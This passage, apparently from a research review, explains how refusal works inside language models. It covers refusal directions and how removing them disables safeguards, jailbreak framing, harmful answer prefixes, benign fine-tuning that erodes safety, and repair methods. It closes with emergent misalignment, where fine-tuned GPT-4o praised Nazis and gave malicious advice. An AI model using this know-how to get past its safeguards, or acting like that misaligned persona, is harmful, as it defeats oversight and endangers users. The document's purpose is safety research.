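The Llama 2 results also show that refusal does not depend entirely on one direction. The edited 70B model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests when its system prompt was in place. That prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, and the model could still act on it with the refusal direction gone. The wording alone does not explain the effect, because the same prompt barely changed the edited Qwen models. (The table has no figures for unedited Llama 2 without a system prompt, so part of the rise in the last column could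 come from leaving the prompt out.)

Safety training also teaches behaviors that this experiment did not measure, such as giving honest advice and avoiding abusive language. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and note that it is unclear what the direction represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

### The same test on newer models

In *Which Words a Model Fears* (November 2026), Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita report a related test on eight models with up to 27 billion weights, including five sizes of Qwen3.5. They added a single word such as "bomb" to the end of each of 96 prompts, then did the same with a neutral word of equal length, such as "garden". Repeating this for 24 such pairs of words gave 2,304 differences in internal activity, which they averaged to get the direction *μ*.

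The researchers then added or subtracted multiples of *μ* at the last two tokens before the reply. Subtracting 1.5*μ* from prompts that contained an added harm word lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding 1.5*μ* to the original prompts raised it by 4 to 39 points. Using 0.75*μ* instead moved refusal in the same direction but by less in every model, while random vectors of the same size changed it by at most 2 points. Larger multiples therefore had larger effects, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the effect was proportional to the multiple.

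The effects are smaller than those Arditi and colleagues found, partly because Zhang and colleagues changed only two token positions in one layer. Zhang and colleagues' direction may also capture something narrower. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of 1,319 harmless requests that look harmful, and subtracting 0.5*μ* lowered this rate by only 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting the same amount had no clear effect on how often it refused 655 toxic requests.

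*μ* seems to capture a reaction to alarming words. Refusal rose by 10 to 49 points when an unrelated harm word was added to 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had previously answered. In a separate chat, Qwen3.5-4B could usually name the word that did not belong, yet the word still made it refuse more often. Some refusals therefore depend on the wording of a request as well as on what it asks for.

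### Several directions that control refusal

More than one direction might be able to switch refusal off. Averaging finds only one candidate for each layer and position, so Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization. They started from a random direction and repeatedly adjusted it so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

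The optimized directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and with fewer side effects. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA normally, 47.8 with the difference in means removed and 51.4 with the optimized direction removed. Across seven models, removing the optimized direction instead of the difference in means made the drop in score 40% smaller on average. Much of the drop may therefore occur because the difference in means also includes things that have little to do with refusal.

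The search also found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues describe each region as a cone, built from perpendicular directions *b*₁ to *bₙ*:

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λₙbₙ*, with every *λᵢ* ≥ 0

A cone contains every combination of the vectors *b* with no negative coefficients, and every direction in it should control refusal. The researchers checked this by sampling 256 directions from each cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, and this decline was larger in small models than in large ones.

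A made-up example shows how removing any one of several directions can be enough to stop refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals, *a* and *b*, exceeds 5, and a harmful request gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 3. Setting either signal to zero lowers the sum to 3, and the model answers. Removing the diagonal direction, which mixes the two equally, lowers the sum to 0. A researcher who compares average activity would find the diagonal and see that removing it stops refusal, but would miss that it combines two signals.

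Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can turn a change in one into a change in another. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore added a stricter requirement, *representational independence*, under which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together disabled more refusals. Removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the difference in means.

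This is reasonable evidence for several mechanisms, but it has two weaknesses. First, an optimizer may find directions that can control refusal but that the model rarely uses. The researchers partly addressed this by showing that adding text to a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions, which led the model to answer 36% of harmful requests. Second, they optimized every direction toward the same sample answers, which they had produced by removing or adding the difference in means. This may have kept the search close to the already known direction.

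Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked instead at how safety training moves a model's activity. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained it further to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and fitted a linear formula for the change:

*x*(after) ≈ *Wx*(before) + *b*

If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I* and *b* would be zero. The researchers split *W* − *I* into perpendicular components and ranked them by how much of the change each explained. In later layers, the largest component was a good predictor of whether the model would refuse.

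Smaller components responded to wording that jailbreaks use to disguise requests. In layer 14, one responded most to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to pieces of the name "ChatGPT", which appeared in an instruction to play a different chatbot. The fictional-framing component slightly opposed the main refusal component, while the role-play one supported it. These scores come from a single prompt that the researchers wrote, so they illustrate the method more than they show how such signals usually combine.

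Pan and colleagues also compared their components with a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found. In early layers, that direction predicted refusal better than the largest component did, but the best of the first 100 components nearly matched it, even though all 100 were almost perpendicular to it. They conclude that the usual refusal direction is probably a sum of several signals, as in the example with *a* and *b*.

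### Recognizing harm without refusing

In Arditi and colleagues' comparison, the models refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the two groups differed in both harmfulness and refusal. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

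Zhao and colleagues found that the models' activity on accepted harmful requests resembled their activity on other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but on other accepted requests at the last token of the template, just before the reply. Refused harmless requests likewise resembled other harmless requests at the earlier token and other refused requests at the later one. So the models' activity seems to reflect harmfulness first and the decision to refuse a few tokens later. A difference in means at the earlier token gives a harmfulness direction, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

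Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

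The first of these results is convincing, because simply pushing the model toward refusing would be unlikely to produce the word "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret. "No" is the correct answer for a cake, but a refusal direction might also promote that word regardless of what the model had concluded about harm. When the request was to make a bomb and the correct answer was "Certainly", adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

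In the comments on a post about the work, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction may indeed work in a shallow way, by promoting words the model has learned to use in refusals.

The distinction matters for suppression because a model can stop refusing while still recognizing harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. A detector they built from the harmfulness signal alone correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text.

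A developer could also try to link the two signals, so that whatever marks a request as harmful also triggers refusal. *HARC* (2026) does this with a fine-tuning method and reports better resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of general ability. The method is meant to resist attacks made through the prompt, not attacks by someone who retrains the model or edits its weights.

### Separation and compliance in 14 models

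If recognizing harm and refusing are separate, a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones should be a poor guide to whether it refuses. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, August 2026) offers a test of this on 14 models with 1 billion to 9 billion weights: seven ordinary chat models, two base models (which have had pretraining only), and five versions that other people had altered to refuse less.

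Messenger used 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The difference in means gave a direction, and the separation between the two groups along it was

separation = (*m*₊ − *m*₋) / *s*

where *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests and *s* is their typical spread. Messenger then gave each model 20 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with.

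Models with greater separation tended to comply less, but the relationship was loose. The Pearson correlation was −0.546 (*p* = 0.043), so separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.423 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). With 14 models and 16 pairs of requests, the measurements are imprecise. Messenger estimates that the typical 95% interval for a separation score is more than 3 units wide, while most of the ordinary chat models scored within a 1.5-unit range, between 4.5 and 6.

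Individual models are more informative than the correlation. Gemma 2 9B had a separation of 4.66 and complied with 5% of the harmful requests. A version edited to disable refusal had nearly the same separation, 4.54, and complied with all of them. DarkIdol, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned to be "uncensored", had a separation of 5.45 and an intact refusal direction, but it complied with 97%. The changes that disabled refusal in the two modified models left most of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in place.

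As DarkIdol shows, a model can keep the refusal direction and still comply, so finding the direction in a model does not mean that its refusals work. Messenger suggests that DarkIdol's fine-tuning may have changed only how later parts of the model turn the signal into words, but did not test this.

### The dispute over a safety subspace

A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations, such as a plane inside ordinary space. If safety had its own subspace in a model's weights, a developer could protect it while training the rest of the model freely. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights for such a subspace and found none that was specific to safety.

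The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and ranked the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then trained the safety-trained models further, either on 20,000 math problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay in the top-ranked directions. If those directions formed a safety subspace, they should have mattered more for the harmful training than for the math.

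The top-ranked directions held about the same share of both changes. Keeping them tended to preserve more of the new behavior than keeping random directions did, but the advantage was often small and applied to the math skill as well as the harmful answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the top-ranked three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with about 3.55 for a random three-quarters. In another test, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the math training and removed the top-ranked directions from the resulting change, which reduced both harmfulness and math performance. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model learns most readily in these directions, whatever it is learning.

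This finding and that of Arditi and colleagues can both be true, because Arditi and colleagues studied the model's activity, while Ponkshe and colleagues mostly studied changes to its weights. Changes spread across many weights can contribute to a single direction in the residual stream, much as thousands of small changes added up to the toxicity offset in GPT-2. Those weights also serve other purposes, so a developer might be unable to isolate safety in them even if refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activity.

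Ponkshe and colleagues also examined activity, and report that harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping regions. Their measure of overlap compares two subspaces:

overlap = ‖*Q*₁ᵀ*Q*₂‖² / min(*k*₁, *k*₂)

The columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the main directions of each set of data, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of columns. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. But two sets of prompts can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every harmful prompt gives activity (3, *y*) and every harmless one gives (−3, *y*), with *y* varying widely in both. Both sets span the same plane, so the overlap is 1, even though the sign of the first number separates them perfectly.

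The overlap result is therefore compatible with a refusal direction, but it counts against the stronger idea that harmful prompts use a part of the activity space that harmless prompts do not. The study's evidence on weights matters more for protecting safety during later training, because it suggests that blocking weight changes in a few directions would also block useful learning.

### Where the refusal direction comes from

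All of these experiments started with models that had already been through safety training, except for the two base models in Messenger's study. It is therefore unclear how much of the refusal direction came from safety training and how much already existed after pretraining.

Messenger argues that safety training creates the separation between harmful and harmless requests. The two base models had separation scores of only 0.48 and 0.69, and two models fine-tuned on data without refusals scored about 1.3. But Mistral 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 1.39 and complied with 95% of the harmful requests, so chat training does not always produce the separation. A low score also does not prove that a base model cannot recognize harm. GPT-2 had no safety training, yet a linear probe could pick out toxic comments from its activity. A base model may represent harm, but not at the last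 token of a request, where Messenger measured the separation.

Pan and colleagues expect safety training to leave existing abilities, such as recognizing toxic content, mostly unchanged and to teach the model new ways to respond to what it recognizes. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the model they trained could already refuse ordinary harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their study does not show that safety training created the direction they identified. They suggest measuring a model's reaction to harm words repeatedly during safety training to see when that reaction appears.

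If models learn to recognize harm during pretraining, safety training may mainly link that recognition to refusal. This link could be easier to break than the recognition itself. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the refusals disappeared but the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

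## Why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can break the link between recognizing harm and refusing even when the training data contains nothing harmful, which researchers call *benign fine-tuning*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues first reported the effect in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They tested the models on 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. After fine-tuning, the share graded most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

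The 2023 study offered two guesses about the cause. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or learning to be more helpful might have conflicted with it. Since then, researchers have tried to find out what fine-tuning damages and whether the ability to refuse is still there afterward.

### The first few words of an answer

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in stock phrases. On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training works mainly by making such openings more likely.

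They first tested the effect of an answer's opening words on base models, which had no safety training. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the start of an answer. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

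*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(first token of *h* | *x*) × *P*(rest of *h* | *x*, first token)

Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, so the answer has a probability of 0.2. If safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability drops to 0.0004. The model now looks safe, but anything that raises the first factor to 0.25 brings the probability back up to 0.1.

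Qi, Panda and colleagues tested whether real models follow this pattern by comparing chat models with their base versions, token by token, on prepared harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens supplied, it did so 57.0% of the time.

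Common training methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to refuse at the start of an answer. People who write example answers do not start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

Fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals because most answers in an instruction dataset start by helping, and training on them may make the model more likely to start that way for every request. If so, limiting changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens should protect refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless tasks with and without a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens. After training on dialogue summaries, the harmful-answer rate was 23.4% without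 the penalty and 3.2% with it, compared with 1.5% before training. For database queries, the rates were 15.4% and 3.2%. The model learned to summarize almost as well with the penalty as without it.

This is good evidence that the opening matters, at least in Llama 2. Gemma-1.1-7B hardly needed the protection, because its harmful-answer rate started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% after ordinary training on each of the same tasks. Harmless fine-tuning therefore does not weaken refusals in every model.

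### Why later words change less

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pattern to how language models learn from a sequence. Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which lists how much the loss would change with each weight. Early tokens influence the prediction of every later token, so the weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. A late token contributes only to its own term and depends on a long context, which according to Bach and colleagues dilutes its signal. As a result, safety training is complete at the start of an answer but incomplete in the rest.

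On harmful requests, the KL divergence between a Llama chat model and a base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 some twenty tokens later. This fits a decaying gradient, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training rarely includes answers that begin harmfully.

Bach and colleagues also count *base-favored tokens*, the words and symbols that the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They treat these tokens as signs of unfinished learning. Most were punctuation and formatting. The count is a doubtful measure, though, because probabilities must add up to 1. When training makes some tokens more likely, it makes others less likely, and those become base-favored. The count was highest at the first few positions, where safety training had the largest effect.

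While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, the researchers lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. When an answer already had a harmful beginning, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Since the penalty amplifies differences between the two models, those differences must have favored safe continuations even late in an answer. Safety training had apparently affected these later tokens, but too weakly to change the outcome on its own.

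Shallow safety training is common but avoidable, because the depth of the change also depends on how developers train. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

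A model appears to keep recognizing that its answer is harmful well after it has stopped acting on that recognition. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and probed the model's internal activity there. The probe separated harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer got longer. Activity at the last ordinary word of the answer gave a much weaker signal.

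### Drifting back toward pretraining

Another explanation is that safety training uses much less data than pretraining. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), language models are *elastic*, meaning that when trained further, they tend to keep what they learned in pretraining and lose what they learned in safety training.

The argument treats a model as a compression program. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well can store it in less space. The theory predicts that when further training disturbs the model, the change in how well it compresses each earlier dataset varies inversely with that dataset's size. On the simplest reading, if the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the disturbance would affect the model's fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as its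 fit to the pretraining data. In the paper's experiments, the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

Elasticity gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to weaken safety more than general knowledge, which models learn from far more data. It does not identify which parts of the network change or explain why the same harmless tasks affected Llama 2 so much more than Gemma. The theory also makes an assumption about how the data are distributed that its creators say needs testing. Because of the cost, they did not follow a model through all of pretraining and safety training, and they have not yet determined how much data it takes for the effect to appear.

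### A refusal signal that survives

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the damage inside the network. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as released, and also versions of each with extra training on either 256 safety examples or about 10,000 refusals. They then trained each version on 100 Alpaca examples and tested it on the 330 prohibited requests and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

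| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

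A version of Llama given extra safety training through DPO did no better, going from 0% to 67.0%. Guo and colleagues contrast these collapses with a drop of about 10% in accuracy on science questions. Llama and Qwen copies that had first been trained on such questions lost 13.5 and 4.7 percentage points, respectively.

The contrast between safety and knowledge is clear in Qwen but less so in Llama, which lost about a third or more of its advantage over random guessing (25%) on MMLU. Training on 100 ordinary examples should not normally do that much damage, which suggests that the training was unusually disruptive. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, 100 harmless examples slightly lowered the released models' harmful-answer rates, to 2.4% in Llama and 4.5% in Qwen. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 9.1%.

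**Fisher information and sharpness.** To locate the change, Guo and colleagues measured how strongly the models' answers react to small changes in their weights. Fisher information captures this sensitivity in a matrix:

*F* = average of *g gᵀ*

change in the answers ≈ ½ Δ*ᵀF*Δ

Here *g* is the gradient of the log-probability of the desired answer, which for safety is a refusal, and Δ is a small change to the weights. *Sharpness* is the largest eigenvalue of *F*, which measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. If the sharpness is 100, moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction changes the answers by about 0.5 on this scale, compared with 0.00005 for an equal move in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01.

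Sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the total that the researchers measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science. Extra safety training then lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, it kept falling in the middle layers but rose by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer, in the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream. For science questions, sharpness in that matrix rose by a factor of only 1.2.

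Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognizing harm to refusing. But the rise in sharpness could be a result of lost refusals as well as a cause. Their measure uses the gradient of a fixed refusal, which is small when the model is already almost certain to refuse. In a simple choice between two words, the gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the refusing word. If *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient grows 50 times and its square 2,500 times, even if the network has become no more fragile. This effect could also explain why safety training seemed to reduce sharpness, but it would not by itself explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

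The same study used a *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next words, as if that layer were the last. At each layer, the researchers took the highest score among words that typically begin a refusal and subtracted the highest score among words that typically begin an answer. A positive margin means that the top refusal word scores higher than the top answer word.

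In the safe version of Llama, refusing words came to score higher than complying words near the output. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for complying words rose earlier and went higher. The model therefore still computed a signal for refusal, but its signal for compliance was stronger. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still represented those requests as harmful.

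Activation patching confirmed that late activity controls the choice. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the margin. After the last layer, the model only rescales this output and converts it into word scores, so the patch replaces almost everything that determines the next word and would have worked nearly as well wherever the damage was. Patches at earlier layers had less effect, which is better evidence of where the difference arises and suggests that much of it arises late in the network.

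### Conflicting gradients and curved paths

An older explanation is that some harmless examples happen to push the weights in a direction that harms safety. A training step on a harmless example changes the safety loss by about

−*η* (*g*ₛ · *g*ₜ)

where *g*ₛ and *g*ₜ are the gradients of the safety loss and the new task, and *η* is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the safety loss goes up. On this view, a developer could protect the model by leaving out the conflicting examples.

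Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict according to two published ranking methods. Under one method, the harmful-answer rate in the Llama version with 256 safety examples was 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for randomly chosen examples. Under the other it was 61.8%. Across all three Llama versions, low-conflict examples still produced rates above 52%. Conflict therefore affects how bad the damage is, but screening it out does not prevent the damage. (The lowest-ranked examples may still conflict with safety to some degree, since the methods only rank them against each other.)

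In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how training can harm safety even when it doesn't conflict with safety at the start. They first explain why one might expect no harm. If safety is sensitive to 10 directions in a model with 3 billion weights, a random change to the weights would have only about three billionths of its squared length in those directions. Unrelated training should therefore almost never move the weights much in those directions.

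Training does not move in a straight line, however. A model with two weights shows what can happen. Let safety depend only on *b*, and let the loss on the new task be

*L* = −*a* − *ab*

Both weights start at zero, where changing *b* does nothing for the task, so the first step changes only *a*. Once *a* is above zero, raising *b* also lowers the loss, so training begins to change *b* too. After a short time *t*, *a* has grown to about *t* and *b* to about *t*²/2. If the harm to safety is ½*λb*², where *λ* is the sharpness, it is about *λt*⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by about 16.

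Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result under three conditions:

- Safety depends on a few directions with high sharpness.
- The first training steps almost entirely avoid those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path toward them.

When all three conditions hold, the harm early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The proof also assumes that the model starts perfectly trained for the safety behavior and that training follows a smooth path. Springer and colleagues say the first assumption can be weakened.

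The theorem shows that harm must follow if its conditions hold, but it does not show that they hold in real fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure the third condition, because calculating the curvature required too much computation. Instead, they calculated how much of the weight change from fine-tuning lay along the sensitive directions. In fully fine-tuned models, this overlap was generally larger for harmful data and bad medical or financial advice than for harmless data. But it did not predict the harm from one set of Alpaca examples, which raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, and it did not track harmfulness in models trained with LoRA.

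These tests show that damaging datasets tend to move the weights in sensitive directions, but not that curvature caused the movement. Fine-tuning also did not always reduce safety, although the paper's discussion implies that some loss is unavoidable. After LoRA training on math problems or dialogue summaries, Llama scored 1.10, no worse than before.

In both 2026 accounts, safety depends on a few sensitive directions, and removing conflicting examples is not enough. The accounts differ on when the sensitivity arises. In Springer and colleagues' theory, the safety-trained model is already sharp in those directions, and fine-tuning moves the weights into them. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the model much flatter and that sharpness returned in the last layers during fine-tuning. Measuring sharpness and refusals every few training steps would help to settle this, because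 a rise in sharpness that comes only after refusals begin to fail cannot have caused the failure.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights throughout training. They defined a "danger" direction as the change in weights after training on harmful answers, and a "safety" direction as the change after safety training. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score fell slowly from 5 to 4 while most of this movement took place, then dropped below 1 even as the movement slowed.

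A slow start followed by a collapse roughly fits a fourth-power law, but it would also fit a threshold beyond which compliance outweighs refusal. The lack of movement along the safety direction is more informative, because it suggests that harmless fine-tuning did not simply reverse the changes made by safety training. The name "danger" may be too strong, since training on harmful answers also teaches a model to answer whatever it receives, and harmless instruction data could teach the same thing.

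### Bringing refusals back

Safe behavior, like unsafe behavior, can disappear from a model's answers while the parts of the model that produce it remain. The evidence for this in Guo and colleagues' models is that a few safety examples restored refusals. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. The safety examples did not restore general knowledge. In one version of Llama, MMLU accuracy had fallen from 66.5% to 30.6%, and it rose only to 32.7% after the repair.

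The study did not give the same examples to a model with no safety training. That comparison matters because refusing may be easy to learn. A model can score 0% by refusing everything, and the paper does not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues also started the models' answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the harmful-answer rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256 safety examples. They argue that the phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the models must have kept that knowledge. But in Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiment, similar phrases worked on base models, which had no safety training. The result shows that the models can continue a refusal, an ability that probably comes from pretraining. The logit lens results are better evidence that something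 from safety training survived.

The timing of safety examples may matter as well as their number. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data while training GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250 examples lowered the harmful-answer rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Far fewer examples worked for Guo and colleagues, who added them after the harmless training, but they used different models and tests.

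A general model trained further for reasoning, medicine or finance may answer harmful requests that the original refused. In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk about work at Peking University, Yisen Wang argues that this training masks safety without erasing it. Simple prompts made a reasoning model safer but worse at reasoning. Disabling neurons associated with reasoning also sharply reduced harmful answers, while disabling random neurons did not.

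The accompanying paper, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), proposes that specialized abilities become so active that they mask the original safety mechanisms. The neuron experiment supports this, but fewer harmful answers do not necessarily mean that refusal has returned, because a model that reasons badly may also be worse at producing a useful answer to a harmful request.

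The repair method is stronger evidence. It trains a small set of added weights so that the model's activity on harmful requests resembles the safer activity the researchers had uncovered. According to Yisen Wang, it restored safety in reasoning, medical and financial models without significantly increasing refusals of harmless requests. Since the training used harmful requests but no examples of safe answers, the models probably still had the ability to refuse.

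A repair can also restore refusals without fixing the main weakness of the original safety training, which is that the model often continues an answer that already has a harmful beginning. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless instructions, which raised its rate of harmful answers to 25.5%, and then lowered the rate to 1.0% with their own corrective training. But when given the start of a harmful answer, models repaired this way still continued harmfully 44.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original chat model.

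Recovery also depends on how a model lost its refusals. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of deliberately removing refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and an edit that removed the refusal direction. All three produced models that scored above 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

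After reinforcement learning, the models still rated harmful requests as violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Prompting them to consider safety before answering lowered Qwen's harmfulness score from 4.99 to 1.53 and Llama's from 4.98 to 2.56. After supervised fine-tuning, the models mostly stopped rating harmful requests this way, and the same prompt lowered Qwen's score only from 4.54 to 4.29 and Llama's from 4.83 to 4.78.

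Kabir and Tiganj then tried to repair the models by restoring the original refusal direction. This worked well for the directly edited models, partly for those trained by reinforcement learning, and hardly at all for those trained on harmful answers. They interpret the last result as evidence of broad changes that no single direction can reverse.

Those models had also lost much of their general ability, so their poor judgment of harm may be part of that wider loss. Llama's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 84.6% to 0.7% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 81.5% after reinforcement learning. Kabir and Tiganj did not measure how many safety examples each model would need to start refusing again, so even the most damaged models might still relearn refusal faster than a model that had never learned it.

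## How narrow fine-tuning brings out a misaligned persona

A model that has lost its refusals does harm only when asked, but fine-tuning can also produce a model that does harm without being asked. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, to write insecure computer code. The model then praised the Nazis and suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

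According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the training data consisted of 6,000 requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, each followed by code with a security hole. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a short list of selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The lower figure probably better reflects the fine-tuned model's general behavior, since a selected list can favor questions that elicit misaligned answers.

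The model still refused a request for a napalm recipe, so it had not simply stopped refusing. It was also much more likely than models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests to give malicious answers to innocent questions such as "What's your wish?"

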